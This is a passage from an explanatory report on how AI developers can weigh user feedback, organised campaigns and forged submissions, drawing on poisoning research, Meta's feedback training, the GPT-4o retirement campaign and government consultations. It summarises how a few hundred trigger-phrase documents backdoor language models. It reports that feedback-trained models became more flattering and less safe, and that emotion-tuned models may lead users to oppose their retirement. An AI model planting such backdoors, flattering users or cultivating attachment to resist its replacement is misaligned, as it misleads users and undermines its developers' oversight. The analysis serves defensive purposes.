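Related evidence comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. Models of every size trained with 250 such documents produced gibberish when given the phrase, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made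 up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones an attack needed. But their attackers wrote the training text, which someone clicking a thumbs-up can't do. The attacks also used a secret trigger phrase, which is an extreme case of a subject that nobody else mentions. In one set of experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The researchers did not test whether behaviour planted in pretraining would survive the full process of turning a model into an assistant.

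An operator can restore some of the protection that a large pool of ratings gives against poisoning by training on a random sample of fixed size. If 1,000 of 10 million stored ratings are poisoned and the operator draws 1 million, the sample will contain about 100 poisoned ratings. If the pool grows to 100 million and the attacker adds no more poisoned ratings, a sample of the same size will contain about 10.

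Oversampling rare ratings gives the users who leave them more influence over the model. Meta's million training examples included 100,000 hearts, about as many as users would leave on 100 million messages. A group that left 100 of those hearts would have reacted to only one in a million of those messages but supplied one in 10,000 training examples.

### Training with and without the feedback

The most direct check is to train two versions of the model that differ only in whether they use the feedback, and compare them. Han and colleagues did this at Meta, comparing a version trained without hearts with the two trained with them at different weights. They randomly assigned users to a version and collected at least a million prompts for each. Users gave hearts 9.7% more often to the lower-weight version than to the one trained without hearts, about a third of the increase at the higher weight.

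In the same comparison, helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell at both weights. The model's tone also became more bubbly. Refusals caused part of the safety problem, because users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot turns down a request, even if it is right to do so. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped. The lower-weight version lost little helpfulness and still gained hearts, which Meta could not have learned by comparing only the two extremes.

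An operator should test the effect of feedback by removing it from the version it plans to release, rather than adding it to the old model. In the invented example with three changes, adding the ratings to the old model leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.06, so the ratings look harmless. Removing them from the finished candidate moves the candid answer from 0.02 behind to 0.02 ahead, which reveals the problem. If possible, the model that training starts from should also be free of earlier rounds of feedback. Otherwise the comparison measures only the effect of the latest ratings, and a slow drift over many versions could pass every check.

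Two training runs can differ by chance, so the operator needs at least two without the feedback to estimate how much they vary. Souly and colleagues trained each of their main configurations three times for this reason. Repeating runs can take considerable computing power, as one of Meta's runs occupied 256 high-end processors for one or two days. A company that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor did, could not repeat the comparison for each release, but could run it on a schedule and whenever it changes how much weight it gives the feedback.

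Then someone has to judge the answers. The people who supplied the ratings are poor judges, since the model has learned to please them, and AI judges can miss errors that a user would point out. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted errors into good answers and asked AI models to revise them, with or without a simulated user's complaint. The complaint raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one.

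A separate AI judge nevertheless preferred the revisions the large model made without the complaint, by 38% to 27%, with the rest tied. Even when only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 55% of the time. These models used the feedback immediately and were not trained on it, but an operator that relies on an AI judge to check a trained model could likewise discard useful feedback. The operator should therefore include questions with known answers in the check and have people read a sample of the other responses.

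### Comparing behaviour by topic

An overall average can hide a large change in one part of a model's behaviour. Suppose 5% of conversations concern relationships, and training on feedback raises the rate of flattery in them from 8% to 16%. If the rate in all other conversations stays at 2%, the overall rate rises from 2.3% to 2.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that overall rise at the usual 95% confidence level, the operator would need about 24,000 test conversations per version, drawn from all topics. Testing relationship conversations separately would require only about 255 per version.

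The list of topics should include those where users are most likely to want agreement, such as relationships and health, and those where a bad answer could do the most damage. It should also include narrow subjects that have recently attracted unusually many ratings, since a coordinated group may be responsible. For each topic, the operator can look for flattery, factual errors, insecure code, and refusals that have become too rare or too common. Hillel and colleagues' results are a reason to use open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones, because the two can give very different impressions of the same model.

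Comparisons by topic can also reveal that the model has turned one person's taste into a general rule. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. An AI model classified only 48% of the complaints they collected from real conversations as containing a lesson that applies to everyone asking the same question. If an operator doesn't filter out the rest before training, people who never mentioned their diet may start receiving vegan recipes.

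Testing many topics produces false alarms. With 100 topics and a 95% confidence level, about five will appear to have changed even if none has. The operator should retest flagged topics on new questions before drawing conclusions, but should not dismiss one just because the overall average looks fine.

### Finding small groups of accounts with large effects

When a model's answers on a topic change after training, the operator needs to know whose ratings caused the change. A useful measure is the smallest number of accounts that supplied half of the ratings on that topic. For example, if a million ratings include 150 about a particular medicine, and 40 accounts supplied 120 of those, the 120 ratings make up 80% of the ratings on the medicine but only 0.012% of all ratings. The accounts' influence would not show up in the channel's overall figures.

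The operator can then remove the group's ratings, retrain, and see whether the answers change. This is like searching for the few votes that decide a ranking, except that each trial requires training. Retraining only the reward model takes less compute. Meta's reward model for hearts had 8 billion parameters, while the language model it helped to train had 70 billion. If removing 120 ratings reverses which of two answers about the medicine scores higher, the operator should hold back the change until someone has investigated. KTO and DPO have no separate reward model, so the operator would have to retrain the language model itself, or a smaller one as a rough guide.

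This search requires the operator to keep a pseudonym for each account, at least until the check is finished. Limiting how many ratings one account can add to a training run makes an attack harder, as it does for rankings. But the members of a 200-person group could each supply one rating, so the operator should also look for accounts that rate the same narrow subject in the same direction within a few days.

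Such a group isn't necessarily hostile. The 40 accounts might belong to patients correcting the model's mistakes about the medicine's side effects, or to someone selling a rival medicine. The operator should check the claim against medical sources before deciding whether to discard the ratings.

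## Weighing organised campaigns by real people

Suppose the 40 accounts rating answers about a medicine belong to members of a patients' association, which asked them to correct the model's mistakes. They are real people who know the subject, and most of them might never have given feedback without the association. The channel has served its purpose if the operator uses their ratings to find errors, but the operator would be wrong to treat those ratings as the opinion of all users. The members would not be to blame for that mistake. They would be at fault if they hid something important, such as payment from a company that sells a rival medicine.

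### Who organises, and what organising reveals

In *collective action* (2008), the economist Mancur Olson gives the classic reason to distrust organised opinion. Members of a large group benefit from a shared gain whether or not they helped to win it, and no single member's effort can secure it, so most do nothing. A small group can more easily make sure that its members contribute, by using "selective incentives", which are benefits that go only to contributors. Olson calls the usual result the "exploitation of the great by the small".

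A change to the invented assistant might save almost all of its 10 million users 20 cents' worth of time a year, but cost 2,000 professional users $500 each. The total gain is about $2 million and the total loss is $1 million, so the change is worth making. But few people would spend five minutes on a comment form to gain 20 cents. Each professional has 2,500 times as much at stake, and if their trade association offers free training to members who comment, the operator may hear only from them.

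Now suppose the change would cost each professional $2,000. The total loss is $4 million, and the change does more harm than good even though 99.98% of users gain from it. A vote of all users, or a perfect reference panel asked only for a yes or no, would approve it. The professionals' campaign may be the only sign of the damage. *Policy Influence*, a study of lobbying in US government agencies, defends mass campaigns on similar grounds. The more people care about an issue, the less it costs to mobilise them, so officials can learn something from a large response about how strongly people feel.

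Campaigns also reach people who would not have acted alone. The companion study, *Public Pressure*, points out that most people may learn about a particular policy and take a position on it only because of a campaign. It also cites Daniel Carpenter, whose definition of capture was used earlier, for the argument that petitions let a minority that would lose an election show that its numbers still matter.

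However, the size of a campaign reflects the organiser's resources as well as its supporters' feelings. If 10,000 people respond after an association emails 20,000 members, half of those contacted cared enough to act, but if it contacted 2 million people to get the same response, only 0.5% did. An operator can ask the organiser how many people it contacted, though it may be unable to check the answer. Strength of feeling is easier to measure in a panel, where the operator can ask people how much a change would affect them as well as whether they support it.

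The evidence on who organises only partly fits Olson's argument. *Public Pressure* matched millions of comments on draft US rules from 2005 to 2020 to the campaigns behind them. One hundred organisations had mobilised more than 80% of the comments, but most of these organisations campaigned for broad causes, and on Olson's argument such groups should struggle to organise. Private interests rarely ran campaigns disguised as spontaneous public support, and those they did run were almost always a response to a large campaign by a public interest group.

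Those 100 organisations also affected which side appeared to have more support. Most commenters supported draft rules under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, which *Public Pressure* attributes to the partisan leanings of the groups that mobilised them. An AI operator could see a similar swing in its comments after one large organisation starts or stops campaigning, even if nobody has changed their mind.

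### Volume and influence in US rulemaking

US agencies generally have to publish a draft rule and invite comments before making it final. Marcum and Paine (2026) analysed 62,432 rulemaking dockets, the files that hold the documents and comments for each proposal, in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* The dockets contained 19.77 million published comments, an average of about 317 each. But a small number of dockets with very large, mobilised responses account for much of the total, and few reach 100,000 comments.

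Large responses are becoming more common. Agencies published an average of 279,000 comments a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, and the increase did not come from opening more dockets. A standing comment form for an AI system may well follow the same pattern, with a few dozen comments in most months and then thousands in a week. If so, its monthly average would be a poor measure of a typical month.

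Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, note that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The law puts more emphasis on the substance of the arguments. In a reply to several campaigns, quoted in *Policy Influence*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a rough count of comments for and against might show public interest in a topic, but that it had to decide on the facts and the law.

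Agencies' decisions seem to follow this principle. *Policy Influence* discusses a study by Balla and colleagues (2020) of 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency referred to campaign comments less often than to other comments, and its final rules were especially unlikely to reflect the changes that campaigns requested. Prasad reports in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* that the average campaign comment was only 223 words. Of the 691 campaigns that Prasad classifies by sponsor, advocacy groups and unions ran 493 and industry ran 198.

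*Policy Influence* objects that this comparison treats the two kinds of comment as rivals. The environmental group Sierra Club, for example, may send a long technical comment from its lawyers and thousands of short letters from its supporters, and the letters may add political weight to the lawyers' case. The study therefore looked at whether whole coalitions got what they wanted, and still found little evidence that campaigns directly improved a coalition's chances.

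The study found some evidence that campaigns influence outcomes indirectly. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved when groups mobilised the public, and coalitions with more legislators on their side were more successful. But legislators disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions, which run few mass campaigns. The study could also have missed a real effect if groups save their campaigns for fights they expect to lose, since this would make campaigns look less effective than they are.

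Detailed comments from businesses have a better record. Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that businesses influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Businesses' influence grew with their share of the comments.

This is partly because courts can overturn a rule if the agency has ignored a serious objection. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study by Wagner, Barnes and Peters of 90 EPA rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the comments detailed enough to require a reply, and also dominated the informal meetings with officials while the EPA was writing the rules. Groups representing the people the rules would protect sent only a few general comments.

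An agency may change a rule after a comment without changing its policy. *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often.

Courts don't usually review how an AI company handles comments, so the company may care less about detailed objections and more about angry customers. Its engineers will still find a precise report easier to act on than a thousand clicks. Suppose a software firm sends the company 20 reports a month, each with test cases and a proposed fix, and answers follow-up questions the same day. Its 240 reports a year would be a tiny share of the feedback next to a million ratings, but the firm may influence more decisions than any other user.

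All of those reports could be accurate and useful, but the feedback is still biased because it leaves out problems that nobody with similar expertise and time is reporting. An operator that looks only for surges in volume would miss this bias. It should also record who supplied the arguments behind each change it makes, and approach affected groups that never appear in that record.

### How categories decided the plain packaging result

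In 2012, the UK government asked whether it should require tobacco to be sold in standardised packs without logos or brand colours. It received 668,433 responses, of which 665,989 (99.6%) were campaign responses. *Standardised packaging of tobacco products*, the government's page on the consultation, defines these as template postcards, emails and letters, single letters with several signatures, and petitions. Each person who signed a petition counted as a separate respondent. The other 2,444 responses were "detailed", meaning they answered several or all of the questions.

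The result depended on which respondents were counted. Hunt (2013), then Health Secretary, told Parliament that among people who gave detailed responses, 53% supported standardised packs and 43% thought the government should do nothing. The tobacco company JTI (2014) countered that almost two thirds of all respondents had opposed the policy.

JTI also complained that some of the "detailed" responses were one-line emails, and that most of the published ones in favour appeared to be based on templates. JTI had an obvious interest in the outcome, but an operator should take the complaint seriously. When the headline figure depends on how responses are categorised, the operator has to define the categories before it sees the responses and apply them equally to both sides.

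Hunt postponed the decision until the effects of a similar law in Australia were clearer. In 2014 the government held a second consultation, on draft regulations, and received 137,711 responses, of which 136,404 came from campaigns. The Department of Health's *Consultation on the introduction of regulations for standardised packaging of tobacco products* (2015) attributes 123,269, or 90%, of the campaign responses to Forest, a smokers' rights group, and 10,001 to the next largest campaign, by the Tobacco Retailers Alliance.

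Of the 1,307 detailed responses, 533 came from convenience stores that sold tobacco, so these were not a cross-section of the public either. The Department of Health stated that its respondents had selected themselves and did not represent public opinion. According to the Smokefree Action Coalition's *Independent review into standardised tobacco packaging*, standardised packs became compulsory in May 2016, after an independent review found them very likely to benefit public health. The campaigns did not stop the policy, but they may have helped to delay it, since Hunt mentioned the "differing views" when explaining the postponement.

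### Campaigns on both sides in 2026

Another UK consultation, which closed on 2 October 2026, proposed plain packaging for vapes and all tobacco products, and tighter limits on displaying them in shops. Vaping groups mobilised opponents through the SaveVaping campaign. SaveCigars, a campaign with industry backing, claimed to have generated more than 1,700 responses. The health charity ASH warned in its guide *Have your say on tobacco and vape packaging, appearance and display* (2026) that these campaigns could skew the result, and urged supporters of the proposals to respond too.

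In the guide, ASH told people which answers to select in each section and said that this should take five to ten minutes. Anyone in a hurry could just agree with every proposal. ASH advised people to agree to all the questions about displaying vapes in shops, but in the same section it said that a total display ban could undermine the use of vapes to quit smoking. ASH itself planned to recommend keeping a limited display. Counting the guided responses as support for a total ban would therefore overstate even ASH's support for it.

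ASH's reasoning also shows how campaigns multiply. Once one side has mobilised, the other has good reason to do the same, because silence may look like weak support. If both sides expect the operator to add up the responses, both will spend money producing more, and people on neither side will make up a shrinking share of the total. An operator can remove some of this incentive by announcing in advance that it will count campaigns separately.

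These responses are also harder to recognise than the postcards of 2012. ASH told supporters that they could leave the comment boxes blank, and a form with only ticked boxes contains no shared wording. An unusual pattern of identical answers may point to a guide, but people who independently agree with every proposal will produce the same pattern.

The consultation also asked people to declare any links to the tobacco industry. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Responses to Public Consultations in the UK* records that governments have treated such declarations differently. In a 2023 consultation with almost 28,000 responses, the UK government separately summarised the 307 from people with declared links and disregarded them when setting policy. In 2022, the Scottish Government gave declared industry responses the same weight as other responses. An international treaty requires governments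 to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests, which gives them a specific basis for disregarding these responses. No equivalent rule covers AI feedback, and an operator that ignored every company with a financial interest would lose useful evidence. Asking for declarations and publishing them would be enough in most cases.

### AI-aided submissions about a go-kart track

Campaigners no longer need to give supporters a template to copy. A go-kart track in Sydney risked losing its lease because of competing demands on its car park, and its operators appealed for help on social media. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) reports that supporters used AI to help write 3,682 submissions to the city council, almost all in favour of the track's application. The previous record for a development application, which stood until May 2026, was 800 submissions.

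The track's operator boasted that the submissions contained 345,000 words and would take council staff 45 days to read. The submissions averaged 94 words each, and at 250 words a minute, one person could read them all in 23 hours. If the 45-day estimate is right, most of that time would go on other work, such as recording and summarising each submission. The council could save much of that time by summarising each argument once.

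Scully and Henderson also describe research on 84 cases in which AI increased the volume of submissions to government services. In nearly nine out of ten, a person sent what the AI had drafted. The people and their opinions may be genuine, but readers can no longer tell from the text how much effort they made. That weakens the argument that a large response reveals strong feeling. AI drafting also makes campaigns harder to detect, because a model can write each supporter a differently worded letter with the same content.

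Scully and Henderson oppose fees and limits on submissions because these also deter people who can now express themselves with AI's help. They would rather count the different groups that support a position than the letters that support it. Their approach suits a comment form with many arguments better than a yes-or-no vote.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The closest AI case took place mainly on social media rather than in a feedback channel. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

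The visible campaign was small and very active. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. More than half of the accounts posted once, while the ten most active wrote 28% of the posts. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. These came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each.

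ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Wu's 6,270 accounts would be fewer than one in 100,000 of them. Many more people may have agreed without posting, but nobody asked a random sample of users.

Usage figures offer another estimate of how many people preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the retirement that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) converted this to about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, but 0.1% of 700 million weekly users would be 700,000. Both figures probably understate this number, because users without a paid plan could not choose GPT-4o and GPT-5 had replaced it as the default.

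The campaign's supporters gave several reasons. In Lai's sample, about 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Wu used an AI model to classify posts and found that 40% gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights or fair treatment. Each post could have up to two reasons.

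OpenAI addressed some of these reasons but did not meet the main demand. It said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. It also said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in January 2026 made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

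Offering a choice of tone is a sensible response to a small group with strong preferences because other users can ignore it, but changing the default affects everyone who has not chosen a tone. A campaign can justify investigating such a change, but only evidence from a wider group can show that most users want it.

The campaign did not stop OpenAI from retiring GPT-4o in February. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of the retirement, which the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called a "calculated breach of trust". 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that supporters were still active in October, when one proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Developers could still use some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that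 this access will end on 14 January 2027.

The campaigners' persistence kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months and perhaps influenced later models. It did not give them lasting control of OpenAI's decisions, so this was not capture. Their case raises a problem that tobacco packaging does not, because the product itself may have helped create the attachment. Wu notes that OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, users' strong feelings are weaker evidence that the model is good for them. This concern hardly applies to someone whose work stopped when the model disappeared, which is another reason to consider the arguments separately.

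Some arguments need an answer even if few people make them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode on 11 December. Users started a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), which says, among other things, that people depend on the feature for accessibility. If the retirement would stop some disabled people from using ChatGPT, OpenAI needs to know that, however many people sign the petition.

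### Counting campaigns and reading their arguments

An operator can begin by grouping responses from the same campaign. *Public Pressure* did this with text-matching methods like those used to detect plagiarism, which work well on templates. For ticked boxes and AI-written letters, the operator can look for identical sets of answers, sudden surges and links from a campaign's website. It can also ask people whether an organisation suggested their response, and make clear that they won't be penalised for saying yes. Sharing an opinion is not enough to put two people in the same campaign.

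The operator then counts each campaign separately. Suppose a developer proposes that its assistant refuse to write eviction letters, and receives 4,000 responses in a month through its standing comment form.

| Source of responses | Responses | In favour | New arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written independently | 300 | 180 (60%) | 17 |
| Tenants' charity guide | 700 | 700 (100%) | 3 |
| Landlords' association template | 3,000 | 0 (0%) | 2 |
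| Total | 4,000 | 880 (22%) | 22 |

The rule has 60% support among independent responses and 22% support overall. The operator should publish both figures, name the organisers and explain how it grouped the responses, because the first figure leaves out 3,700 real people and the second is largely determined by the landlords' mailing list. Neither figure estimates what the affected population thinks. That would require a reference panel that includes tenants and landlords who don't use the assistant.

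Next, someone reads each distinct argument once and records a reply to it. If the landlords' template is 223 words long, one person would need about 45 hours to read all 3,000 copies, but less than a minute to read it once. Software can pick out anything supporters added to the template, so staff can read those parts too. One of the two arguments found only in the template might be that some tenants need a written notice before they can get emergency housing. The operator should check whether that is true. If it is, the rule needs an exception, even if every independent response supported the rule.

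In a channel that never closes, the same campaign may return every month. The operator should count people rather than submissions, so that 3,000 landlords who write every month for a year are not recorded as 36,000 opponents. It should also keep the list of arguments and replies from month to month. If the landlords repeat an argument it has already answered, the operator can point them to its reply, but it should reopen the question when someone supplies new evidence or circumstances change.

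## Keeping out forged and automated submissions

An operator can use submissions to count a campaign's supporters only if real people sent them. In two large government consultations, one British and one American, officials concluded that more than three quarters of the responses were fake.

### The 2023 vaping consultation

In October 2023, the UK's health department asked the public about plans to phase out smoking and make vapes less attractive to children. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the department judged 90,835 (76%) to be the work of bots and analysed only the other 27,921. Among these, 79.6% of those who answered a question about disposable vapes wanted restrictions and 18% did not.

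Public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the case in October 2026. They calculated that if the department had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) emphasises that removing the suspected bots reversed the apparent balance of opinion.

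The department said it made its decision partly because the suspect data did not fit the route people take through the form when they fill it in by hand. It also said that many responses were duplicates, and that they often arrived at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses. Maani and Gilmore later obtained details of the answers under freedom of information law. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that 90,833 of the 90,835 responses answered only three questions, and that over 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions. None contained written comments.

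Together these signs are persuasive, but nobody outside the department can check them. The department refused Maani and Gilmore's first request, for all the responses, because of the cost. It then refused a narrower request for the suspected bot responses, citing exemptions for national security and law enforcement. It eventually released the content of the responses, but not the technical data behind the classification. Maani and Gilmore therefore could not verify that the responses came from bots. They also could not identify who sent or sponsored them, although they thought the scale and consistency suggested a coordinated campaign.

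The study does not establish that AI generated the responses, although news reports such as *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026) attributed them to AI. An ordinary script can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times, and the responses included no written text that an AI model might have produced.

The sender used far more responses than it needed to reverse the majority. Based on the published percentages, about 26,800 valid respondents answered the question, with roughly 21,300 in favour of restrictions and 4,800 against. About 16,500 forged responses against restrictions would have produced a tie. If the department's filter had caught only 80% of the suspected bots, the remaining 18,000 would have put opponents ahead.

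The remaining respondents were still unrepresentative after the bots were removed. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48% of individual respondents but 26% of the population. Those aged 13 to 17, whom the vaping proposals were meant to protect, made up 1% of individual respondents but nearly 6% of the population. Even after removing bots, an operator needs a reference panel to find out what the public thinks.

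### The 2017 net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules. These stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated and announced in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

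| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies hired by a broadband industry group | Over 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people's, without their consent |
| A 19-year-old student using software | Over 7.7 million | Against repeal | Fake |
| Unknown | Over 1.6 million | Against repeal | Fake, many with addresses outside the US |

The industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on its campaign. In internal documents, it described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. It hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketing, to sign up real supporters by offering gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of these companies made up the responses instead. They copied names and addresses they already had and claimed those people had agreed to take part. One used details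 stolen in a data breach and posted online.

The FCC repealed the rules in 2017. In May 2021, three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million and change their practices. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three more firms, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, agreed in May 2023 to pay $615,000. LCX and Lead ID had each fabricated responses for 1.5 million people, and Ifficient had supplied more than 840,000 fake responses from companies it had hired. James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. She criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's involvement.

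Several of the same lead generators had worked on other campaigns, and James found fraud in nearly all of them. These lead generators had produced over a million fake comments on other proposed rules and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions. An operator that discovers a source of forgeries should therefore check its older results for submissions from the same source.

James found about 9.3 million forged comments against repeal and 8.5 million for it. A filter that caught only one side's forgeries could have been worse than no filter. A check against a list of US residents would probably have rejected many of the fake names and foreign addresses, but it would have accepted the lead generators' comments because they used real people's names. If it had removed all 9.3 million forgeries against repeal and none of those for it, two thirds of the remaining 12.7 million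 comments would have been forgeries supporting repeal.

Detecting a stolen identity requires asking its owner, so the operator of a comment form can write to a random sample of the people named in its submissions and ask whether they sent them. It should use contact details from an independent source where possible, since a forger can supply an email address along with the name. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that James wanted agencies to block unauthorised bulk submissions and to hold advocacy groups and their contractors accountable for comments they send on other people's behalf. She also wanted the groups to make sure those people had consented.

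The two cases differ most in when the officials acted. The UK health department removed the suspect responses before it analysed the rest, but James's findings came more than three years after the repeal. An AI developer that took that long to find forged ratings could have trained dozens of models on them by then.

### What gives forgeries away

The signs that the health department described also occur in honest responses, and an operator needs to know whose responses each check would remove.

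Duplicate submissions are easy to find, but they often come from honest people. A form with three questions and three possible answers to each allows only 27 sets of answers, so at least two of any 28 honest people will give identical answers. Thumbs ratings allow only two answers. A long passage of identical text is better evidence of a common source, but that source may be a campaign template. Davey (2023), in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*, reported that 26% of individual vape users' submissions to an Australian government consultation contained template text from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry. A duplicate filter could have removed all of those submissions, including any from people who sincerely agreed with the template.

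AI-written text makes this check much weaker. Investigators caught the net neutrality forgeries because the scheme was relatively crude, and AI can write more convincing comments in large numbers (Schneier on Security, 2021). Software that compares meanings may still group differently worded letters together, but it will also group letters from strangers who happen to agree.

Timing reveals a program that sends hundreds of responses a minute. But honest people also respond in bursts after a news report, a service failure or an email from an association, and a class of students voting on compar:IA during a lesson would look much like an automated burst. Some operators also measure how long a person spends on the form, which can wrongly exclude people who write their answer elsewhere and paste it in. AI makes pasting more common, because someone who drafts a comment with a chatbot may paste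 300 polished words a few seconds after opening the page.

A patient forger can avoid a timing check. If the suspected vaping bots had spread their responses evenly over the eight weeks, they would have sent one every 53 seconds, still more than three times the honest rate. But in a channel that never closes, a forger could spread the same 90,835 responses over a year and send fewer than 250 a day.

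Counting responses per IP address identifies a program that runs from one place. But everyone in an office, university or library may share an address, as may many customers of a mobile network. The check can therefore exclude people who rely on a library computer because they have no internet connection at home, as well as people who use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their own address for privacy. Forgers can't evade the check by writing better responses, but they can rent access to many addresses. If honest people ask AI agents to fill in forms for them, many of their responses may arrive from the same few data centres.

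The best of these signs is a combination of answers that the form doesn't allow. Online forms often show a question only to people who gave a certain answer earlier. If a form asks for an English region only after someone says they live in England, a response that combines Wales with an English region can't have come through the form in the normal way, but a program that sends data straight to the website's server can easily produce one. The health department has not said exactly which mismatch it found. Blank answers alone would not have been enough, because most questions were optional and a genuine respondent who cared only about disposable vapes might have skipped the rest.

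This check can still exclude someone whose browser failed halfway through, who went back and changed an earlier answer, or who opened the form before the operator altered it. It can also exclude people who responded on paper if a clerk mistyped their answers. Using AI to write the answers doesn't hide an impossible path through the form, but an AI agent that completes it page by page in a browser will leave a normal path, so this check is likely to become less useful.

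Some automated submissions are not forged, so even a perfect bot detector would not identify forgeries perfectly. Someone with a disability might ask an AI agent to complete one form for them, then approve every answer themselves. A program sent that response, but a real person is behind it and nobody has lied about who they are. An operator that deletes everything a program sends will exclude such people, possibly including some who could not have responded otherwise.

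### How a filter can do as much harm as the forgeries

Suppose a developer receives 10,000 responses to a proposed rule through its comment form, of which 9,800 are genuine and 200 are forged. The developer's filter removes 90% of the forged responses (180) and wrongly removes 3% of the genuine ones (294), so 62% of the responses it removes come from real people.

If the department's classification was right, this filter, with the same error rates, would have flagged about 81,750 forgeries and 840 honest responses in the vaping consultation, so 99% of the responses it flagged would have been forgeries. A filter that works well during an attack can therefore be a poor choice for an ordinary month.

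The wrongly flagged responses may also come mostly from one side. If the rule's opponents often use a template, the filter might flag 5% of honest opponents but only 1% of honest supporters. The overall rate is still 3%, but the filter now removes 245 honest opponents and 49 honest supporters.

| Responses counted | For the rule | Against the rule | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest responses only | 4,900 | 4,900 | 50.0% |
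| All responses, no filter | 5,100 | 4,900 | 51.0% |
| Responses left after filtering | 4,871 | 4,655 | 51.1% |

The filter removed nine tenths of the forgeries but made the result slightly less accurate. If a one-point difference would not change the decision, the developer would do better not to filter the responses.

An operator can measure its filter's errors. Members of a reference panel are known to be real, so the filter is wrong whenever it flags one of their responses. If it flags 30 of 1,000, the false-positive rate is about 3%, with a margin of error of one percentage point. This test may underestimate the rate in the open channel, because panel members receive individual invitations and are less likely to copy a template or share an address. The operator should also contact a random sample of the people whose responses the filter flagged in the open channel. To estimate how many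 forgeries get through, staff can submit test forgeries, count how many pass and then delete them.

The operator can hold flagged responses in a separate file instead of deleting them, ask each sender to confirm by email or through their account, and restore the responses that are confirmed. This reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, because honest people will sometimes miss the message and a forger who controls the accounts can confirm too. If the operator publishes the result with and without the flagged responses, everyone can see how much the filter changes it. The health department published the number of responses it had removed, which is how Maani and Gilmore came to study the case.

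### Surges of AI-written submissions

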